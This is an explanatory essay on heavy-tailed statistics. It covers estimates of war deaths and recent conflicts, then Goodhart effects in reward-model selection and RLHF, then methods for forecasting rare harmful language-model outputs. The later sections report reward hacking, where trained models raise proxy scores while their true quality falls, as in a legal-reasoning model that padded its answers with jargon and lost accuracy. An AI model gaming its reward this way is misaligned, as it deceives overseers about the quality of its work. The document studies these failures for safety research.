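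For this reason Taleb prefers to estimate the tail exponent first and calculate the mean from it. The exponent is easier to estimate because every value in the tail helps to estimate it. For a simple power law that begins at L and has exponent a, the mean is L × a/(a − 1), or 3L when a is 1.5. But the mean becomes very sensitive to a as a approaches 1. It is 6L when a is 1.2 and 11L when a is 1.1, and the formula no longer applies when a is below 1.

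### A ceiling at the world's population

The true mean for war deaths cannot be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb use this limit to calculate what they call the shadow mean, which is the average implied by the fitted tail instead of the average of past conflicts. They first scale each death toll to today's population. They then replace each scaled toll y with

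z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

where L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the world's population, which they set at 7.2 billion. For most conflicts z is almost the same as y. A toll of 73 million becomes about 73.4 million. Half of humanity becomes about 5 billion, and z grows without limit as y approaches H. Since z has no ceiling, Cirillo and Taleb can fit the usual heavy-tailed formula for values above a threshold. They then convert the fitted distribution back to actual deaths, where the ceiling guarantees a finite mean.

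For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths in today's terms, the sample mean is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. Other thresholds give ratios of 1.9 to 2.9, and Taleb's book reports ratios of 3.3 to 3.8 from a later version of the analysis. The 36.9 million figure is hard to reproduce, as the published formula and parameters give about 31 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean. The past average probably understates the risk, but it is unclear by how much.

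The method assumes that the power law describing recorded conflicts also holds for deadlier ones, almost up to the death of everyone alive. No recorded conflict killed more than 19% of the world's population, the estimate for China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century. With the published parameters, about 60% of the shadow mean comes from conflicts deadlier than that. Capping deaths at the world's population makes the mean finite, but it provides no evidence of how common such conflicts are. If wars tend to end well before they kill a fifth of humanity, the shadow mean is much too high.

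The scaling also treats ancient conflicts as if they could have spread across the whole world. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that a war in ancient Italy could not affect people in Australia, whereas a modern war might. Their results do hold up well against poor historical records. They randomly removed up to 10% of the large conflicts, 100,000 times, and the fitted tail still implied an infinite mean in more than 99% of cases. But this tests only for errors within the range of recorded conflicts.

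### What to count

Some of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Pinker's long peace concerns great powers and developed countries, whereas Clauset counts every war between states, and Cirillo and Taleb add civil wars and massacres. Peace among the great powers could be real even if the worldwide rate of large wars has not changed. Clauset himself suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more conflict in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

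Dividing deaths by population can reverse the result. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined wars from 1816 to 2007 and found a decline in their size only when he divided battle deaths by the world's population. The scaled figure is the right one for measuring the average person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects to using it to study what produces wars, because it implies that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much since 1800 that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are no rarer or smaller.

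Later work has not settled whether war has declined. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the heavy tail of war sizes to argue against a decline, although he did not dispute that battle deaths had fallen since the Second World War. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) tested and calibrated new techniques for heavy-tailed data, then used them to find changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994, whether or not they adjusted the data. The changes around 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the world wars, which fits the count of large wars in Clauset's data, where 1914–1939 looks more unusual than the decades after it. The period since 1950 may therefore differ from that of the world wars without being more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

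### Causes of peace

If counting wars cannot show for another century whether war has declined, evidence about the causes of war becomes more important. For storm surges, the physics of wind helped to estimate a tail that the measurements left uncertain. Clauset's 2018 paper lists the spread of democracy, peacetime alliances, trade and international organisations as the usual explanations for a decline in war. He told Nautilus that a change might be detectable in less than 100 to 140 more years with a model that includes who fights, where and why.

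The causes of war are much less certain than the physics of wind, and they can reverse. Alliances break up, democracies become autocracies and trade declines. Clauset suggests that some causes of peace may even create later causes of war, as when closer economic ties provoke a nationalist backlash. A good explanation of the past eighty years may therefore not apply to the next eighty.

Nuclear weapons could make large wars rarer while making the tail heavier. Governments may avoid wars that could destroy their own countries, which would help explain why the great powers have not fought each other. But a nuclear war could kill far more people than any war on record, and an average over past wars would not show the heavier tail. This is compatible with Pinker's distinction between the chance of war and its severity, and it supports Taleb's warning against judging the danger by how often wars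 occur.

There is reasonable evidence, mostly from changes in how today's developed countries deal with each other, that war between them has become less likely. There is much less evidence that a war with tens of millions of deaths has become less likely, because a single failure of deterrence could cause one.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, cited in OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Africanews' *Interethnic conflicts* (2026) notes that only two years since the end of the Cold War were deadlier, one because of the Rwandan genocide and the other because of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

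About 153,000 of the deaths occurred in conflicts involving at least one state, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*. There were 65 such conflicts, the most since 1946, and the number of conflicts between states doubled from four to eight. Another 76,500 people died in attacks on civilians, according to Gunnarsson (2026) in *UCDP*, an Uppsala University announcement. Most of these deaths were in Sudan, where massacres around the city of El Fasher killed about 60,000 people. UCDP's provisional count for the first four months of 2026 was almost twice the count for the same months of 2025. Our World in Data cautions that early figures for 2026 are especially uncertain and often too low.

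One bad year does not show that the tail has changed, and neither did several quiet decades. The Second World War killed about 12 million people a year by Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, about fifty times as many as died in war in 2025. The great powers have still not gone to war with each other. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine weakens part of Pinker's case, because he cited the near disappearance of territorial conquest and gave a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of a war that had become less likely.

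The war in Ukraine is easily large by Clauset's definition. The Public's *2025 was a record year for the number of armed conflicts worldwide* reports at least 94,700 deaths there in 2025 alone. The war is the only clear case of a new large war between states since his data ended in 2003. At the 1823–1939 rate, we would expect between three and four such wars in that time, and at the slower post-war rate about two. Even at the higher rate, the chance of at most one is about 12%.

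## Choosing the best by an imperfect score

War deaths are themselves heavy-tailed. When someone picks the best of many candidates by an imperfect score, the heavy tail may instead be in the score's errors, and the highest scores can then be a poor guide to quality.

Developers of language models routinely select answers by an imperfect score. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer's system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the score is a proxy for human judgement.

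Best-of-N selects answers from the upper tail of the score distribution. With 64 answers, the highest-scoring one is above the 99th percentile nearly half the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that standard tests of reward models average over all answers. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores would therefore hardly show up in these tests.

The general worry is Goodhart's law, usually phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Whether the regularity collapses depends largely on the tail of the measure's errors.

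### True value plus error

Suppose the score is the true value V plus an error X, and that the two are independent Gaussian quantities with mean 0 and SD 1. For an answer with score m to have true value v, its error must be m − v. The probability density of v given the score is therefore proportional to

e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(m − v)²/2)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times e^(−(v − m/2)²), which is a bell curve centred on m/2. The expected true value is half the score, however high the score, so selecting for a higher score always raises the expected true value. If the variances differ, the fraction is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) instead of one half. The same regression to the mean keeps the highest scorers on ability tests from being the highest achievers.

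Now suppose the error follows a power law with tail exponent a. The ratio of the density of an error of m − v to that of an error of m is about (1 − v/m)^(−(a+1)). As m grows, this ratio approaches 1 for every plausible v, so the score stops distinguishing good answers from bad ones. A score of 20 SDs comes mostly from error, because a true value that large is practically impossible, and such a rare error is about as likely on a bad answer as on a good one. The expected true value therefore falls back towards the average as m grows.

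*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result by dividing the possible true values into ranges. The error's tail is too flat to change the relative probabilities of ordinary values, and extreme values are too improbable to affect the average. The proof requires the error's tail to be slightly more regular than heavy-tailedness alone guarantees, and the true value's tail to be sufficiently lighter than the error's.

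The table gives the expected true value at each score when the true value is Gaussian. All three error distributions have an SD of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and the Student t has four degrees of freedom, as in the earlier examples.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.95 |
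| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

At a score of 2, the Student t error looks slightly better than the Gaussian one, and results at that level give no sign of the fall at higher scores. About 1 answer in 12,000 scores above 10 with the Student t error, compared with less than one in a trillion with the Gaussian. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an expected true value of 2.7 with Gaussian errors and only about 0.5 with Student t errors.

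Gui and colleagues find the same three patterns when the true value has an upper limit. Selection by a score with Gaussian errors keeps improving towards that limit, Laplace errors lead to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors eventually bring the result back to average. In their simulations, up to N = 512, Student t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a downturn at all six correlations tested. A higher correlation delayed the downturn but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest N tested.

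### Correlation among the top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between score and true value changes among the highest scores. With Gaussian errors, the correlation approaches zero very slowly. In the equal-variance example, it is 0.71 across all answers, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 1 in 10,000. This decline is due to range restriction and is harmless, since the expected true value keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

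If the true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, score and true value have exactly zero correlation among scores above a certain point, so further selection neither helps nor harms. With a power-law error, the correlation becomes negative and can be as low as about −0.5. A worse answer needs a larger error to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. The worse answers that pass therefore tend to have higher scores.

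A heavy-tailed error does no harm if the true value has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and true value then approaches 1 among the top scores, because the most extreme scores come mostly from extreme true values.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, selecting no smaller a fraction than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the overall correlation. With r = 0.9, this means keeping nearly half the candidates, and choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict in general. In one of their examples, where both parts follow power laws, it would stop at the top 1 in 256, but the harm begins only at around the top 1 in 4 million. In the equal-variance Gaussian case, it would allow no selection, even though selection always helps.

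### Staying close to the original model

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer x a probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

in units called nats. The hope is that the reward model stays accurate on answers similar to those it learned from.

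Kwa and colleagues show that this hope can fail if the score is heavy-tailed. Raising the combined probability of all answers that score above a high threshold t from p to c/t adds at least about c to the average score. The resulting KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/p] nats. Under a power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

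For example, suppose p is t⁻³ and c is 10. With t at 1,000, 1% of the trained model's answers score at least t, instead of one in a billion. This raises the average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15 nats. With t at a million, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Raising the average of a standard Gaussian score by 10 would require at least 50 nats. In the heavy-tailed example, almost all the answers are the same as before, so if the true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly have improved.

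The theorem shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise the score and the distance together. They also prove that when the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the small model Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

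Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with Llama's average of 0.33. It was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is some evidence against an exploitable heavy tail, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Both reward models are also small by 2026 standards, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them.

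### A proxy that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

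They fitted the gold score with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants:

Best-of-N: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

For best-of-N, the distance d is given by d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000, so even a harmful trend can be extrapolated well. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had only the effect of stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

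*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Gaussian dilution cannot explain the fall, since under it the gold score always rises with the proxy. To explain it, Gao and colleagues use a distinction that *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Manheim and Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, even in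 answers that are far too long.

Gao and colleagues believe the extremal form mainly caused the fall. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that independent errors explain it, because the reward models they measured were light-tailed, but they allow that OpenAI's models might have had heavy-tailed errors. Either explanation can produce a peak followed by a fall, so the level at which the fall ends is more informative. With independent heavy-tailed errors, the result returns to the original model's average, so a fall well below that average means the errors depend on quality or the relation itself has changed.

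### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues themselves think real reward models violate it, and they give an example where light tails are then not enough. The true value is a standard Gaussian. Answers within one SD of average get a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others get no error at all. Nearly all very high scores then come from the middling answers, since only they can have a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises. It should tend to 1, because among the middling answers the best ones still need the smallest errors. Either way it stops rising.)

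If the errors vary most among bad answers, selection can do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues simulated this with Gaussian errors, and in one of the failing cases the score still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse answers. The expected true value then falls without limit as selection gets stricter, which can't be predicted from the error's mean and variance alone.

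Majka and El-Mhamdi show that harder selection still raises the true value, whatever its correlation with the error, if the two are jointly Gaussian and the true value has the larger variance. But in an example where the true value is exponentially distributed, the error has a power-law tail, and the worst answers have the largest errors, harder selection drives the true value to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what we would expect if the true value and error were independent.

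### Newer experiments

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The best gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, that quantity increases by only 40%. (For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well.)

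The growth resembles that from choosing among independent Gaussian values using noisy comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that much of the loss is ordinary dilution. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the best N for each proxy, and a developer without one could easily choose an N beyond the point where the gold score peaks.

Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on tasks with checkable answers, using published pools of 32 answers per prompt. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, harder selection seldom made results worse, and did so only in code generation. But 32 answers reach only about the top 3% of scores, so the test cannot rule out failures at more extreme scores.

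One failure in their larger pools, which had 256 answers to each mathematics problem, looks extremal. The reward model Tulu worked well when it received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, the share of correct selections peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. Masking the question but keeping the usual conversation format largely removed this drop, so the unfamiliar format seems to have contributed more to it than the missing question.

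Recent training results range from a plateau in the gold score to a collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the gold score levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. If the proxy score were made up of equal Gaussian parts, gold score and error, 50% of the gain would be unmatched, but the gold score would keep rising.

Other experiments train models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model checks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate gold test at around step 240. By step 600, its gold score had fallen to about 28%, while its proxy score had risen to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

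Checking the criteria more accurately did not solve the problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Random scoring errors would not easily produce this reversal. More likely, the rubric left out qualities that training then made worse.

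*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes the clearest collapse, in a model trained for legal reasoning. In the first 45 of 476 training steps, the model's proxy score rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was only about 0.007, but training software often reports this per token, so the divergence over a whole answer may have been much greater. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Independent errors cannot explain such a large fall below the original model.

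### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, and pessimistic methods give even less weight to the highest scores. Both lose some of the benefit of selection when the score is reliable, so *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the score's upper tail for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. The paper reports better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

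However, they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many answers score close to 1, which is different from a power-law tail. The method also uses only the scores, which aren't enough to determine whether the tail comes from scoring errors or from exceptionally good answers.

Another option is to compress the score so that it has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case in training, but it can introduce a new error. A trading program with capped rewards, for instance, would get no extra penalty for losses beyond the cap. Compression that keeps the answers in the same order also doesn't help best-of-N, because the same answer still scores highest.

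Averaging several reward models with independent errors reduces the typical error. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the average is still as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed model in it. They suggest using methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of outliers.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements as the language model changes. If they do so at k evenly spaced stages, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score rises by βd × ln k. The logarithm implies diminishing returns, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports in practice. Retraining reduces the extremal part of the problem, since the reward model learns from the newer kinds of answers, but leaves the regressional part unchanged.

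*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's accuracy matters most among the best answers, so those are the answers most worth labelling. Gui and colleagues use such labels to limit N. On one half of the data, they compare the true value of the top-scoring answers with the average for all answers. If the top-scoring answers are worse, they cap N, then check on the other half whether the cap helps. This method did about as well as soft best-of-N.

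Setting a cap of this kind requires answers whose true value is known, and the number required grows with N, because best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of scores. To pick the best of 10,000 answers, for example, developers need to know how good the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 are. They can get this information more cheaply by generating a very large pool of answers and paying people to judge only the highest-scoring ones.

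## Rare harmful outputs from language models

A developer about to release a language model has to worry about the worst answers it will ever give. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3 million harmful answers a day at a billion queries a day. To lower that limit to one a day by counting alone, testers would need 3 billion queries without a failure, which is three days of the model's entire traffic. The limit would hold only if the test queries were a random sample of what users later ask.

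A harmful answer may be rare because few queries provoke it. It may also be rare because language models generate text partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Most tests try each query only once or a few times, so testers learn little about how often a given query would produce a harmful answer.

### A score for near misses

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 1% and one with a p of one in a trillion will probably both get a safe answer in a single trial, but the first is much closer to failure. A test can therefore provide useful information about failures even if none occur.

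Measuring p for every possible harmful answer takes many samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes only one calculation, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive word, but it excludes every other way of giving the same information.

They then convert each probability into a score:

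ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score ψ rises with the probability p. The score has no limits, but every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The forecast assumes that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Now let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives −ln n = aQ + b, and therefore

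Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is exp(−e^(−Q)). (Jones and colleagues print ln n − b in the last step, which does not follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who analyse the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, have the plus sign.)

To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 queries, these range from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Suppose the fitted line passes through a score of −2.5 at the top 1% and −1.5 at the top 0.1%. Then a is −2.30, b is −10.36, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 1 to the score.

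| One query in | Score | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 | +0.5 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | +1.5 | 80% |

The first two rows are within the range of the test, and the rest are extrapolated. In this invented example, the worst query in the test would probably get a safe answer, but the worst of 100,000 would get an unsafe one more often than not.

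The straight line is the exponential tail that van Dantzig assumed for the North Sea. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it over the other forms in extreme value theory partly by analogy with model training. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing used. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, so it might follow a similar line. This analogy is much weaker support than storm physics provides for the Dutch estimates, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

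### How good the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics where a model should refuse to help. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

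| Forecasting the worst query | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses are less alarming than they sound. Mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion is a thousandfold error, but it makes little difference to the danger of a single query.

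Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the log-normal fit's average error by only 0.08 powers of ten, compared with 0.68 for the line. Most of the extra queries have ordinary scores, so they improve the fit at the centre of the bell curve but don't correct its tail.

Underestimating the highest scores causes even larger errors in forecasts of how many queries are dangerous. Jones and colleagues also predicted the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, using only test sets in which that share was too small to detect. On average, the straight-line fit was wrong by a factor of about 6 and the log-normal fit by about 4,500.

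Many slightly risky queries can also add up. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, even though no single query is likely to produce one. Forecasts of this combined chance were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude with the straight-line fit and 2.5 with the log-normal fit.

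Some other experiments came closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key information anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would elicit that information more than half the time. In multiple-choice tests of behaviour such as seeking power, the line's average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But a developer mostly needs a forecast when no test query has yet exceeded a probability of 0.5, and in those cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

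The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking them required running the larger set too. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues describe this as needing only "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot", which seems optimistic because ten points determine the line's slope only to within about a third. In the example above, an error of that size in either direction changes the 55% forecast for 100,000 queries to 31% or 73%, and its effect on the score grows with each further power of ten.

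### When the worst queries are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum separate this random error from errors that depend on the shape of the tail. The random error tends to make forecasts too high because of how the method estimates the rarity of each of the ten scores. This is probably one reason fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. A tail heavier than exponential makes the line too low, and a lighter one makes it too high.

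A kind of query that is missing from the test can do more damage. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only the other queries. A deployment of a million queries would contain about 100 of them and produce about 50 harmful answers. A record of ordinary storms has the same problem when a rare type of storm is missing from it.

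Schwarzer and Niekum found the same kind of underestimate with real users' queries. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050 prompts from the same collection, only about eight times as many.

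Schwarzer and Niekum change the model itself, because a better forecasting formula cannot predict rare harmful outputs if common queries carry no information about rare ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Since a model could also become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous, they use only adjustments that lower a score.

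In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training aimed directly at that risk. But the large training set has to contain the rare kinds of input, so a kind nobody thought to include could still cause a surprise.

### Measuring probabilities too small to count

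Both approaches need a risk score for each query, and estimating that score for realistic harmful answers takes many samples. If p, the probability of a harmful answer, is one in 10,000, 500 sampled answers have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one. Seeing ten harmful answers would take about 100,000 samples for a single query.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models with one to four layers. They fed the models random text from eight sources and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 runs, while they used 4.3 billion runs per source to establish the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

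Fitting a Gaussian to the model's internal scores worked barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. A more refined extrapolation split the model's internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones. This method worked better than the Gaussian fit, but importance sampling worked best.

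Importance sampling means drawing from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply it to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from an altered version of the model that is more prone to failure. If the original model gives answer x the probability P(x) and the altered one gives it q(x), the estimate from k sampled answers is

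p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose that the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and that each is 2,000 times as likely as it would be from the original. Of 500 samples, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05, and dividing it by 500 gives a p of one in 10,000.

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the altered model produces some kinds only very rarely, most runs miss them and the estimate is usually too low. The estimate may also look precise, because the samples that would show the problem are missing. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the altered model with the original and searching for the mixture that gives the most stable estimates.

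The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison covers only the less extreme cases, because the direct estimates used 10,000 answers per query and are unreliable for probabilities below about one in 10,000. Some of the reported probabilities are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial systems.

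For each of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
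| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. It doesn't measure how often they got one, since a single harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count. These models are also small by the standards of 2026, and the figures don't apply to larger ones.

Another language model judged the answers, and when harmful answers are this rare, even a few mistakes by the judge could distort the results. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even from a model that never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests this judge is much more accurate than that. If its errors were spread evenly, it could have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The large increases for the Llama and Qwen models are therefore probably real,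 unless their refusals are much easier to misjudge.

Researchers can estimate even lower probabilities for a small model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read. They cut a finished story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected each new version using a rule that favoured hard-to-read text. Because they knew how strongly the rule favoured such text, they could correct for it when calculating the probability.

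The method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did, using about the same number of generated tokens. The distribution was strongly non-Gaussian. Some of the least readable stories repeated one syllable over and over, unlike any children's book, yet the model assigned them fairly high probability. In parts of the far tail, doubling the length of the sampling run changed the estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

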